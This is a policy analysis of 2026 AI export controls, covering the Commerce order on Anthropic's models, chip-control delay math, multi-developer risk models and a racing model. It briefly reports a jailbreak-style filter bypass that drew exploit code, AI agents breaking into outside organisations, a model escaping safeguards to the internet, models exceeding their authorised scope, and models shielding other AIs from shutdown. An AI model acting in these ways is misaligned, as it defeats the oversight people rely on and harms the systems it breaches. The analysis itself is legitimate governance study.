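In June 2026 the Commerce Department restricted a finished model. Anthropic had released the model in two versions on 9 June. Fable 5 was open to the public, with filters to block dangerous cybersecurity requests. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small group of partners to use in defending computer systems. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), researchers at Amazon worded requests in a way that got Fable to identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, adds that officials learned of this through Amazon's chief executive.

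On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, requiring it to get a licence before giving either model to any foreign person anywhere, including foreign members of its own staff in the United States. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everybody.

Lutnick did not explain why the restriction was necessary. The Straits Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* reports that he cited laws on civilian technology that an adversary's military could use for intelligence. The law firm Mayer Brown's analysis *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* (Mondaq, 2026) identifies two legal grounds. One is a power to impose interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other lets BIS require a licence when there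 is an unacceptable risk that an item will be diverted to military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia.

People still disagree about what prompted the letter. Anthropic believes it was the Amazon report. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) mentions a different account, that officials feared a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos and might distil it. That account rests on one source, and Anthropic says the government never raised the matter.

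Anthropic objected in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that a narrow way around its filters was no reason to recall a model used by hundreds of millions of people. It later reported that every model it tried, including its own much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could produce the same demonstration of the exploit. Anthropic ran these tests itself and had a lot of money at stake, but if the result is right, the order withheld an ability that people could already get from a model anyone could download.

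The two sides settled the matter in stages. On 26 June Lutnick exempted Anthropic's foreign employees and a list of trusted partners from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. On 30 June the department lifted the controls on Fable 5, and users worldwide got it back the next day. Only a set of American organisations regained access to Mythos 5. Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new filter that it says blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases, though the filter also refuses more harmless programming requests than before. OpenAI avoided a similar clash by agreeing to the government's request to release GPT-5.6 first to vetted partners (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*).

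Mayer Brown's lawyers found little precedent for the order. In 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS had advised companies that letting foreigners use software over the internet was not an export, provided they received no technology or source code. The regulation on military intelligence names particular countries, but Lutnick applied it to foreigners from every country. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada has sued to have the order set aside.

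### What the order was protecting against

Everything known about the order suggests that it was a response to misuse. Its legal ground concerns foreign intelligence services, and the reported trigger was a technique people could use to get help with hacking. Anthropic responded by filtering users' requests. It has since proposed a scale that rates such techniques by how much ability an attacker gains, for how many tasks, with how little effort, and how easily the attacker could find the technique. None of these criteria measures whether a model behaves badly without being asked.

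The order would also have been an odd way to guard against loss of control. It sorted people by nationality, so American staff could lawfully keep running Mythos 5 inside the company, with fewer safeguards than the public version had. Mythos 5 was one of the models that broke into outside organisations during Anthropic's misconfigured tests, and a licence requirement for foreign users would not prevent such a test. The order might even have locked out foreign staff who would notice a problem. Graylin and Rosenwasser estimate that up to 70% of technical staff at leading American developers are foreign-born, though some of them will have become citizens.

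The order did show that the government can get a frontier model withdrawn within hours, which could be valuable if a released model turned out to be misaligned. But Anthropic shut the model down worldwide only because it couldn't tell foreigners from Americans. A company with better identity checks could have obeyed the order and kept serving its American customers.

### The turn to other suppliers

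Foreign governments and companies learned that Washington could cut them off from an American model overnight. The French president warned that European governments could not build on models that might be switched off, Woodward and Rogoyski report. The day after the order, Z.ai released GLM-5.2 with weights that anyone may download and use commercially, and advertised access without borders. The city of Rio de Janeiro followed one day after that with an open model based on Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba. The Japanese developer Sakana promoted Fugu Ultra as offering "frontier capability without the risk of export controls".

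Graylin and Rosenwasser treat all three announcements as responses to the order. The advertising may well have been a response, but a large model can't be trained in a day, so Z.ai must have been planning GLM-5.2 for months. The shift to Chinese models had also begun much earlier. On OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to many models, Chinese open-weight models went from under 2% of traffic in late 2024 to a majority in 2026, according to the same article. Price is enough to explain much of that growth. The order gave customers another reason to switch, but it is too soon to tell how many acted on it.

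Woodward and Rogoyski compare the situation to satellite navigation. The United States kept the ability to deny GPS to others in a crisis, which was enough for Europe, Russia and China to spend tens of billions of dollars on their own systems, even though most European states were American allies. Few countries could build their own frontier AI. The United States and China control about 90% of the computing power used for it, so most states that want an alternative to an American model will run or build on a Chinese one. Controls on American models can therefore lead more places to run open-weight models, which their developers can't monitor or switch off.

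### How much delay a compute cut buys

The controls on chips have a more measurable purpose, which is delay. Better methods cut the compute needed for a given capability from *C*₀ today to *C*₀ / *g*ᵗ after *t* years, where *g* is the yearly gain in efficiency. A rival that can afford *C* operations will reach that capability when

*C*₀ / *g*ᵗ = *C*

An export control that cuts the rival's compute by a factor *R* leaves it with *C*/*R*. It must now wait until a later time *t*′, when the requirement has fallen that far:

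*C*₀ / *g*^(*t*′) = *C* / *R*

Dividing the first equation by the second gives *g*^(*t*′ − *t*) = *R*, and therefore

delay = *t*′ − *t* = ln *R* / ln *g* years

The table applies this to several sizes of cut, using values of *g* across the wide range of published estimates.

| Cut in the rival's compute (*R*) | Delay at *g* = 3 | Delay at *g* = 6 | Delay at *g* = 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 0.6 years | 0.4 years | 0.2 years |
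| 10 times | 2.1 years | 1.3 years | 0.6 years |
| 25 times | 2.9 years | 1.8 years | 0.8 years |
| 400 times | 5.5 years | 3.3 years | 1.5 years |

Delay grows with the logarithm of the cut in compute, so going from a tenfold cut to a hundredfold one only doubles it. Leaks also shorten the delay less than one might expect. Suppose a country would have 100 units of compute without controls and can make 4 units itself. If the controls stop everything else, *R* is 25 and the delay at *g* = 3 is 2.9 years. If the country then gets another 6 units through smuggling and renting compute abroad, it has two and a half times as much compute as before, but the delay is still 2.1 years. A leaky control can therefore be worth having, but a government gains only a limited amount of extra delay by making it perfect.

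The formula assumes that the rival benefits fully from better methods, which may be wrong if a shortage of chips also limits its experiments. If the rival's requirement only halved each year, a tenfold cut would take 3.3 years to make up. Distillation shortens the delay by letting the rival improve faster than its own research would allow.

The formula also assumes that the rival's compute stays fixed after the cut, but in reality it grows. If it grows by a factor *h* each year, with or without the control, the delay shrinks to ln *R* / ln(*gh*). With *g* = 3 and compute growing fivefold a year, which is about the recent rate for the largest training runs, a tenfold cut delays the rival by only about 10 months. However, a control may also slow the growth itself. If the rival's compute grows twofold a year under the control instead of fivefold, each capability takes about 1.5 times as long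 to reach, so one that was two years away becomes three years away, and one that was four years away becomes six. Controls on chipmaking equipment are meant to work this way, by slowing the growth of chip factories year after year.

### The size of the gap

An official needs to know *R* to use the formula, and the published figures are far apart. In *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, his testimony to a Senate subcommittee in December 2025, Chhabra (2025), Anthropic's head of national security, said that the best American-designed chips were about four times as capable as China's best and that American-designed chips probably outnumbered Chinese ones by about a hundred to one. Together, those figures put Chinese output at about 1/400 of the American level. The forecast that Huawei will produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 puts it at 1/25. The two comparisons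 cover different years and sets of companies, but a sixteenfold difference shows how rough these numbers are.

Both figures also cover only what each side's chip industry makes. Chinese developers use foreign chips too, including ones bought before the controls, sold under licence (such as the H200), rented in Southeast Asia, or smuggled. Chatham House describes smuggling as reportedly widespread, with Malaysia and Singapore as alleged grey markets, but gives no quantity. Congress has been considering a Chip Security Act that would require companies to verify the location of their chips, which would help measure smuggling as well as enforce the controls.

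One can also estimate the compute gap from how far behind Chinese models are. CAISI estimated that DeepSeek's V4 Pro was about eight months behind. In the simple version of the formula, that lag corresponds to a compute gap of about 2 times at *g* = 3 and about 15 times at *g* = 60. If compute is growing fivefold a year on both sides, the gaps are about 6 and 45 times. Unless efficiency is improving very fast, these gaps are much smaller than the gap in chip production. The other sources of chips, distillation, and concentrating scarce chips on a few training runs could each explain part of the difference, but nobody has published figures good enough to estimate how much each contributes.

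The measured lag of eight months is a rough upper limit on the delay the controls have caused so far. They caused all of it if Chinese developers would otherwise have been level with the Americans, and less if the Chinese would have been behind anyway. They could have caused more only if China would otherwise be ahead, which is possible given its advantages in electricity and engineers, but is not the usual view. On this evidence, the chip controls had caused a delay of several months by 2026, and probably not much more. The limit could rise as chips wear out and frontier training runs grow, because a country that falls further behind in compute each year may not feel the full effect for some time. It also depends on the tests used to measure the lag, which can make a follower look closer than it is.

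### Tighten the controls, or expect less of them

Chhabra told the senators that the controls had "meaningfully constrained" Chinese AI, and that the important question was where the competition would stand without them. He cited an April 2025 speech in which Xi Jinping conceded that China was short of key technologies and had to "face up to the gap". Chhabra blamed the controls' loopholes on slow action by governments. The Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan were late to match American restrictions on chipmaking equipment, so Chinese factories had time to stockpile it and could still get parts and servicing. He recommended keeping strict controls on AI chips, including those in the H200's class, and tightening the controls on chipmaking equipment. He considered the equipment controls the most durable American leverage, because a full set of machines gives a country lasting production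 capacity and is exceptionally hard to develop at home. He also asked for limits on renting chips abroad, which BIS has now imposed, and on Chinese companies' access to American models.

Anthropic competes with the companies it wants to restrict, which is a reason to check its figures. It has also given up revenue for the same policy by refusing customers with Chinese majority owners since September 2025. Chhabra argued almost entirely from military and political rivalry. He raised misalignment only near the end, when he proposed voluntary standards and complained that leading Chinese developers did not usually publish their tests for it.

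Chatham House accepts that the controls limit Chinese companies' compute, but disputes that limiting compute limits capability. It argues that the shortage has pushed Chinese developers to find more efficient methods. Graylin and Rosenwasser go further, writing that three years of escalating restrictions did not open a lasting gap, and that the gap narrowed while China built a cheaper and more self-sufficient industry. But the gap could have narrowed for other reasons, and it might have closed if Chinese developers had been free to buy any chip they wanted. DeepSeek's success is ambiguous in the same way. It did well with limited compute but might have done better with more, and its efficient methods would have been useful either way.

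It is also hard to say how much of China's effort to replace American chips results from the controls. Chhabra describes self-sufficiency as long-standing policy in Beijing, and the H200 episode gives him some support, because China preferred its own chips even when Washington offered better ones. A critic can answer that a country that has been cut off once would be foolish to depend on the same supplier again. Both explanations are plausible. If Beijing was always going to build its own industry, the controls have cost the United States some sales and little else. But if they turned a slow programme into an urgent one, they may have shortened the period in which any American chip control can work.

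Chatham House proposes adding controls on who may use large amounts of compute through the cloud and who may query the most advanced models. Allies would agree on these controls together so that companies can't move to the country with the laxest rules. Chhabra asked for similar controls on cloud access, and the two now disagree mainly about how long compute will stay scarce enough to control.

The two effects also arrive at different times. A cut in chip imports slows a developer within a year or two, while a domestic industry good enough to replace those imports may take a decade or more to build. An official who expects dangerous systems before 2030 can reasonably accept faster substitution later in exchange for delay now. If those systems are twenty years away, the delay will have ended long before they appear, and China will probably be making its own chips by then.

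## Which part of the risk export controls leave in place

Even perfect export controls on chips would leave some developers able to train frontier AI. How much the controls reduce the risk depends on how many developers remain, how likely each is to lose control of a system, and whether they would all fail for the same reason.

### Fewer developers, less risk

As before, if developers fail independently of one another, the chance that at least one of them loses control of a dangerous system is

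P = 1 − ∏(1 − *p*ᵢ)

where *p*ᵢ is developer *i*'s own chance and ∏ means multiplying together the terms for all the developers. Suppose there are five developers, one of them in the country that imposes the controls, and each runs a 5% risk. (These numbers are invented.) The total is 1 − 0.95⁵, or 22.6%. If the controls shut out three of the four foreign developers and leave one ally with a licence, the total falls to 9.8%. Shutting out the ally too would bring it to 5%. No control on foreigners can lower it further, because the remaining 5% belongs to the home developer, who never needed an export licence.

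A domestic safety law on its own has a similar limit. If it cut the home developer's risk from 5% to 1% while the other four developers carried on as before, the total risk would fall only to 19.4%. If export controls also shut out three of the foreign developers, the total would be just under 6%.

These calculations assume that each developer's risk stays the same when others join or leave. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, drops that assumption in a model where a catastrophe at one developer ruins all of them. In the model, the chance of catastrophe is 53% with two competing developers, 75% with three and 81% with four or five. These levels are only illustrative, because the 75% is an assumption taken from someone else's scenario. The model assumes that the number of developers doesn't change the industry's total danger at a given speed, so the whole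 increase comes from developers moving faster when they have more competitors. Excluding a developer could therefore reduce the risk by more than the simple formula implies, if the remaining developers slow down.

### When developers fail for the same reason

Developers who copy a model also copy its faults, and developers who use the same training methods may share faults too. If the only danger were a 5% chance that the standard methods have a hidden flaw that would make every developer lose control, the total risk would be 5% with five developers or with one, and shutting some of them out would not reduce it.

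Safety engineers call this a common-cause failure. It is the reason a second backup generator adds little if the same flood would drown both. In practice, part of the risk is probably shared and part is each developer's own. If *c* is the chance of a shared flaw and *q* is each developer's chance of failing for its own reasons, the total for *n* developers is

P = 1 − (1 − *c*)(1 − *q*)ⁿ

The table keeps each developer's overall risk at 5% and varies how much of it comes from the shared flaw.

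| Share of the risk with a common cause | Total, five developers | Total, two developers | Gain from removing three |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.6% | 9.8% | about 13 points |
| Half | 14.4% | 7.4% | about 7 points |
| Four fifths | 8.9% | 6.0% | about 3 points |
| All | 5.0% | 5.0% | none |

Reducing the number of developers helps less the more misalignment comes from a cause they all share. Someone who blames standard training methods should therefore expect less benefit from excluding developers than someone who blames carelessness by individual developers.

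Excluding a careless developer can greatly reduce the total risk even if developers' failures share a cause, because a careful developer might notice a flaw that a careless one would miss. The total risk is at least as high as the risk from the most dangerous developer, however their failures are linked. If the same flaw creates a 2% risk at the home developer and a 10% risk at a careless foreign one, excluding the foreign developer lowers the total risk from 10% to 2%.

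The right measure of risk also depends on how much damage one failure does. Removing three of the five developers cuts the expected number of failures from 0.25 to 0.10, whether or not the failures are linked. If each failure did limited damage, as the break-in at Hugging Face did, expected harm would fall by 60%. The chance of at least one failure is the better measure when a single failure would be a disaster for everyone.

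Nobody can yet measure how strongly developers' chances of losing control are linked, but some evidence shows how closely their models' ordinary mistakes are. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no questions whose outcomes were known. The models' errors had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82, which might reflect overlapping training data, similar human feedback or a shared architecture. However, part of the correlation arises because the study calculates each error by subtracting the outcome from the forecast, and the outcome is the same for every model. Three forecasters who answered "50%" to every question would have perfectly correlated errors even if they had learned nothing from one another.

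Comparisons with chance avoid this problem. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) cites findings that models from different providers choose the same wrong answer more often than they would by chance. According to the paper, counting providers may overstate how diverse a group of models is.

A wrong answer isn't misalignment, but *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) addresses misalignment more directly by examining whether different alignment techniques fail in the same ways. It covers only a sample of techniques, but it recommends prioritising research on those least likely to fail when the leading ones do. The behavioural tests gave mixed results. Models from both countries protected other AI systems from shutdown, which suggests a shared tendency, but GPT-5 and Grok 4 differed sharply in whether they would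 accept their own shutdown. The truth probably lies in the middle rows of the table.

### Five places the risk could come from

A chip control affects developers and users in very different ways, depending on how they get their chips and models.

| Source of the risk | Effect of a chip control | Rule on conduct that would reach it |
|---|---|---|
| Leading developer at home | Leaves it untouched | Domestic law on training, testing and internal use |
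| Developer in a licensed ally | Prevents it only if officials refuse the licence | The ally's own law, or safety conditions in the licence |
| Rival with its own chips | Delays it | The rival's own law, or an agreement with the rival |
| User of open weights | Leaves it mostly untouched | A rule on the original developer before release |
| Thief of weights | Leaves it mostly untouched | Security duties on the developer who holds the weights |

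OpenAI needed no export licence to run the agents that broke into Hugging Face, because it ran them on OpenAI computers. Export controls on chips might even increase the supply to domestic developers, if manufacturers sell at home the chips they can't sell abroad. A rule on developers' conduct could have required OpenAI to stop the test after the security alert in June.

Officials can refuse to license chip sales to an ally, but once they approve a sale, the ally's developer can make the same mistakes as an American one. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes that only developers who submit to safety oversight should be able to accumulate large numbers of advanced chips. Export controls would then help enforce that oversight, but only while the ally had no other supplier.

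Restricting chip imports delays a rival that makes its own chips, but the delay grows only slowly with the size of the cut in compute. The rival's systems remain a danger, and so do the leader's own. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), a companion paper on rivalry between countries, models a leader and a follower who can each cause a global catastrophe. In the model, if the leader picks the steady pace that minimizes total risk while keeping its lead, the chance of catastrophe is 57%, with 24 percentage points coming from the leader's systems and 33 from the follower's. The leader's government could reduce its own share by law, but would need the follower's cooperation to reduce the rest.

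A user of open weights needs few chips, so a control on large shipments does little except limit how many copies the user can run. Barnett describes two ways to restrict the use of a dangerous model that already exists. Inspectors could look for forbidden work on the chips, or verify that the chips run only approved models. Making the developer test the model before release is much easier, but an American rule on releases would not bind the Chinese developers of leading open-weight models.

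Export licensing doesn't stop someone from stealing a model's weights. Only a rule that makes the developer guard them would help, and such a rule would be hard to meet. Belfield noted in 2024 that no company had reached the third of five security levels defined by RAND, a research organisation, which is the level likely to stop criminal gangs and dishonest insiders. According to *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), corporate security is unlikely to withstand a well-resourced state. A state that stole a model might guard it better than the original developer did, but it would still have to keep the model under control.

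### How far domestic laws reach

Some governments already regulate how frontier developers behave. California's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), for example, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it, according to the California Legislature's analysis of the bill. They must also send the state's emergency office a summary, normally every three months, of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. This reporting requirement covers a danger that export controls miss, since most of the agents in the July attack ran on a model that OpenAI did not plan to release.

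Illinois modelled its law largely on California's and on New York's RAISE Act. It adds a yearly independent audit, which the other two states do not require, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The audit duty begins in January 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The bill defines catastrophic risk to include risks from the "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a frontier model, so the definition can cover risks from a model before its release. The European Union's AI Act covers general-purpose models that developers place on the EU market, even if the developer is based elsewhere.

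These laws can influence developers far away. Davis Wright Tremaine argues that the three state laws amount to a national standard in practice, because frontier developers will want to operate in those states as well as the rest of the country. The same incentive applies to foreign developers that want American or European customers, but it has little effect on those that serve only their home market. A state would also struggle to enforce its law against a developer that has no staff or property there and only posts its weights online. CBS News' *With new Democratic Congress incoming, Illinois Gov. JB Pritzker calls for federal* reports that the Illinois law has a threshold of $500 million in annual revenue. That threshold could exclude a developer that gives its models away.

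Federal law does not fill the gap. The White House accord that leading American companies signed in September is voluntary and sets no penalties and no limit on the speed of development. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill, would cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, but it could also displace parts of the state laws. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that the bill would bar states from imposing their own transparency, audit and incident-reporting requirements. One of its sponsors, Lori Trahan, has since proposed letting stricter state laws stand.

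A law that slows only domestic developers could increase the danger. In the model in *Agreements Have a Clock*, a ceiling on the leader's monthly risk lowers the chance that the leader's own systems cause a catastrophe from 75% to 65%, ignoring the follower. When the follower is racing, the same ceiling raises the global chance from 80% to 97%. The ceiling slows the leader most near the end, when systems are most dangerous, which gives an unrestrained follower time to catch up and build equally dangerous systems. A rule that fixes the shares of compute for capability and safety research throughout lowers the global chance to 41%. These numbers depend heavily on the model's assumptions, but a government that wants careful developers at home has a good reason to care how fast developers elsewhere are moving.

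### Which tool should come first

Defenders of export controls can reply that it would be a large gain if fewer developers reached the frontier, and reached it later, and that the controls are worth having even though, like any single safety measure, they are incomplete. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) calls export controls one of the few tools that can stop a dangerous build-up of compute before it happens. The controls may also reduce misuse and other dangers. As *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out, having several independent risks makes it more likely that at least one leads to catastrophe, so reducing any of them is useful.

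Export controls address only part of the risk, and their defenders generally agree that other measures are needed too. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) proposes keeping advanced AI from rogue or incautious actors through export controls and security "as well as other methods". Hendrycks and colleagues combine control of chips with protection of research secrets and weights, and with safeguards on the AI systems themselves. The disagreement is about which measure governments should put first when they have limited time, staff and influence over other countries.

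In the five-developer example, if failures are independent, shutting out three developers reduces the total risk from 22.6% to 9.8%, while a rule on conduct that halved every developer's risk would reduce it to 11.9%. Exclusion is slightly better in that case, and a government can attempt it without its rivals' agreement. If the whole risk has a common cause, exclusion leaves the total at 5%, while the rule would halve it to 2.5%. But nobody has shown that a rule could halve the risk, and one that only produced more paperwork would be worth much less than a working chip control.

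There is also a case for starting with whatever is hardest to undo. Barnett classes losing the ability to track chips as difficult to reverse, and a state's refusal to accept international inspections as reversible. Governments can't easily find chips once they have been smuggled, whereas a legislature can still pass a safety law next year, which is a good reason to keep the chip controls while working on other rules. However, Barnett considers the development or release of a catastrophically dangerous model almost impossible to reverse, and a domestic developer could do either without exporting any chips, so rules for domestic developers are also urgent.

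The value of *later* is harder to judge, because export controls delay the excluded developers and not the leader. If the standard methods share a hidden flaw, the leader will run into it first, at about the same time as it would have without controls. The delay would help if people survived that failure and the others learned from it, or if the leader used its extra time to look for the flaw. In Gan's model, if the leader pauses for 12 months, cutting the follower's own research speed by a quarter lowers the chance of a global catastrophe only from 29% to 28%. The cut also lets the leader pause for about six weeks longer without losing its lead, and if it takes those extra weeks, the chance falls to 24%. In this model, most of the benefit of slowing the follower therefore depends on the leader using the extra time to pause.

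## Whether a lead over rivals is spent on safety

Many defenders of export controls expect a country with a larger lead to be more careful, because it can delay longer without being overtaken. Suppose a developer's safety team asks for four months to find out why a new model cheats. If the nearest foreign rival is eight months behind, the managers can agree and keep half of their lead. If the rival is only two months behind, the delay would let it overtake them, and they will probably refuse. On this view, denying chips to rivals gives the leading developers more time for safety work. It would therefore reduce the risk at those developers, which chip controls do not otherwise restrict.

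### Amodei's changing reasons

Dario Amodei is the best-known advocate of this argument, but he did not start with it. In January 2025, days after DeepSeek's R1 model set off a fall of about 17% in Nvidia's share price, he published *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*. He expected that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would need millions of chips and would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. He argued that if China could get that many chips, both it and the United States would have such AI, and China might pull ahead by directing more of its talent and capital to military uses. If China couldn't, only the United States and its allies would have it, at least for a while. Amodei conceded that smugglers could hide a trade worth $1 billion, but thought a $100 billion trade would be hard to hide.

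In that essay, Amodei treated the lead as a way to get further ahead. He reasoned that because AI systems can help build better ones, "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage". He did not suggest using any of the lead to build more carefully, and a country can't use the same months to do both.

Anthropic's May 2026 paper on 2028 brought caution into the case for a lead. It argued that if Chinese developers were level or close behind, companies in both countries would feel pressure to skip prudent testing, and governments would hesitate to require it. With tighter chip controls and action against distillation, American models could be 12 to 24 months ahead by 2028. The paper calls this lead "breathing room" for democracies to set rules and norms, but its favoured scenario doesn't include anyone slowing down. Around the same time, Amodei wrote in another policy essay that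 measures such as export controls and transparency laws "are not enough", though they had felt like all that was possible.

By September, Amodei wanted the industry to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he explains that he saw little point in a pause in 2023 because models were then so weak that studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Researchers can learn a great deal from today's models, so he thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, provided developers used it to advance alignment.

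Amodei proposed three steps. Each company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on speed, and governments would try to coordinate with China. "Pacing" did not mean halting training. He also wanted the slowdown to preserve the American lead, so he asked Washington to "not sell powerful AI chips or semiconductor manufacturing equipment to China", as Stan (2026) reports in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*.

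Amodei connected the two policies most directly in the second part of the essay, on 30 November. According to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), he argues that stricter export controls would help the United States keep its lead and so give companies room to develop their models more carefully. He also asks Congress to require testing, and to make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve future ones.

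In under two years, the reason given for seeking a lead changed from securing lasting dominance to allowing time for caution, while the advice about chips stayed the same. The new reason could be a rationalisation, or the policy could be good for more than one reason. Either way, Anthropic would profit from the policy, because it competes with Chinese developers. *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* (Seth, 2026) reports that in July the company urged tighter controls because those rivals were rapidly closing the gap. The argument depends on how the leading developers would behave with a bigger lead, and Anthropic is one of them, so its assurances on that point need independent support.

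### A model of the race

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled the trade-off between speed and safety mathematically in their 2013 paper *Racing to the Precipice*. Several teams compete to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. Only the winner's AI affects the outcome. It is safe with probability equal to the winner's *s*, and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

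A team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's safe victory at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it regards a rival's safe victory as no better than a disaster. The parameter μ measures how much skill matters compared with risk-taking. When μ is small, a mediocre team can beat a good one by taking fewer safety precautions.

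Suppose two teams know each other's capability and enmity between them is complete. The leader's capability is 1.4 and the follower's is 1.1, so the lead, Δ, is 0.3. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.5, its score (capability minus safety level) would be 0.9, and the follower could beat it with a safety level just under 0.2. The chance of disaster would then be just over 80%, but the follower gets nothing by losing. To be sure of winning, the leader must be able to beat a follower that takes no precautions, so it can't set its safety level above 0.3. At that level, the chance of disaster is 70%.

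With *e* = 0.5, the follower has something to lose. Suppose the leader chooses a safety level of 0.6. If the follower lets it win, that is worth 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 to the follower. To overtake, it would have to reduce its own safety level to below 0.3, which is worth less than 0.3. It therefore accepts second place, and the chance of disaster is 40%. In general, the leader can afford

*s* = Δ / *e*

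up to a maximum of 1. When enmity is complete, the leader can be exactly as careful as it is ahead, which is what defenders of export controls say about countries. When there is less enmity, the same lead pays for more caution.

The next table gives the chance of disaster for μ = 2, averaged over the teams' random capabilities and calculated from the model's equilibria.

| Teams and enmity | Teams know no capabilities | Teams know their own | Teams know everyone's |
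|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Two teams, *e* = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, *e* = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman concluded that extra teams and extra enmity between them can both increase the danger, especially when risk-taking matters more than skill. To their surprise, information about where teams stand increases it too. A team without this information chooses a level of safety that suits the average race, but teams that learn they are nearly tied each have a strong reason to cut corners on safety.

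Export controls can reduce the risk of disaster by widening the lead. If they lower the follower's capability from 1.1 to 0.8, the lead doubles from 0.3 to 0.6, and with complete enmity the chance of disaster falls from 70% to 40%. But controls may also increase enmity. Suppose a control widens the lead from 0.3 to 0.5 but makes the follower so resentful that *e* rises from 0.5 to 1. The leader's safety level then falls from 0.6 to 0.5, which makes a disaster more likely. A control reduces the risk only if it increases the lead by a larger proportion than it increases enmity.

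The result about information is weaker evidence against governments monitoring each other's chips than it appears, because the teams in the model learn only how capable their rivals are. Inspections would be meant to let governments see how careful a rival is being and agree to match it, which the teams can't do.

The model also assumes away the main point in dispute, which is whether a leader would use its lead for something other than safety. Its teams care only about the outcome of one race, so a leader puts its whole lead into safety. A real company can use a lead to win customers, and a government can use one to build better weapons. Anthropic's own paper says the competition has no finish line. If it goes on indefinitely, a leader that spends its lead on caution this year will have a smaller lead next year, so it may prefer to save its lead.

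### What developers did in 2026

In February, Anthropic added a version of the argument to its Responsible Scaling Policy, which describes the safeguards it intends to have in place as its models become more powerful. It had previously pledged to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported that under the new version, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

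Because this comes from a company known for its concern about safety, it is good evidence that a narrow lead discourages caution. But it is poor evidence that a wide lead would produce caution, since Anthropic gave up a promise to stop and said only that it might stop if it was far enough ahead. The competitor also need not be Chinese.

The actual pauses came after the summer's break-ins. On 18 August, OpenAI announced that it had stopped deployment-focused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks. In *Path to Astra*, it reported that it had also held back its largest planned run of that kind until 28 August. In September, an internal model got round security safeguards and reached the internet without permission, and OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). At the end of that month, Reuters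 relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which in internal tests had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope.

OpenAI deserves some credit for shelving a nearly finished product, which is expensive. But it was responding to failures it could hardly ignore, and it kept working on stronger models. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that by the end of November, OpenAI had rated a model called GPT-6.2 Astra at the high level for AI self-improvement.

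Anthropic stopped using some of its riskier training environments for several weeks in the summer and halted outside cyber evaluations, after finding that its own models had broken into other organisations. Its decision in November to delay its next generation of models is more informative, because Amodei says no incident prompted it. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company postponed pretraining from November to January, by at least six weeks. Anthropic will use the time to protect the models' weights and improve their alignment. It has also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. Dozens of technical staff have moved from capability work to alignment, security and safeguards, and more than 100 others are following.

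After training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using it in research on making future models more capable. That is far shorter than the 60 to 90 days Amodei wants Congress to require of everyone. One would expect this difference if he believes his own argument, because waiting gives a company's rivals an advantage only if they don't wait too.

Amodei calls the six-week delay "very substantial", and it is a fairly large share of the lead over Chinese developers, about a fifth if they are six or seven months behind. The delay is smaller relative to how much Anthropic has sped up. METR found that Anthropic's rate of capability progress nearly doubled over the past year, mainly because the company uses its own AI in research, according to Diario TI, which cites TechCrunch. A company that progresses twice as fast but stops for six weeks still makes nearly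 1.8 times as much progress in a year as it used to.

Amodei says Anthropic has often given up revenue or substantial parts of its commercial lead for its mission. The 2026 record partly supports him. Leading developers gave up some of their lead for safety, but only weeks of it, and mostly after something had gone wrong. American developers had been ahead of Chinese ones for years without pausing like this, so the break-ins explain the timing of the pauses much better than the lead does, though the lead may have made pausing easier to accept.

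### Competition between American companies

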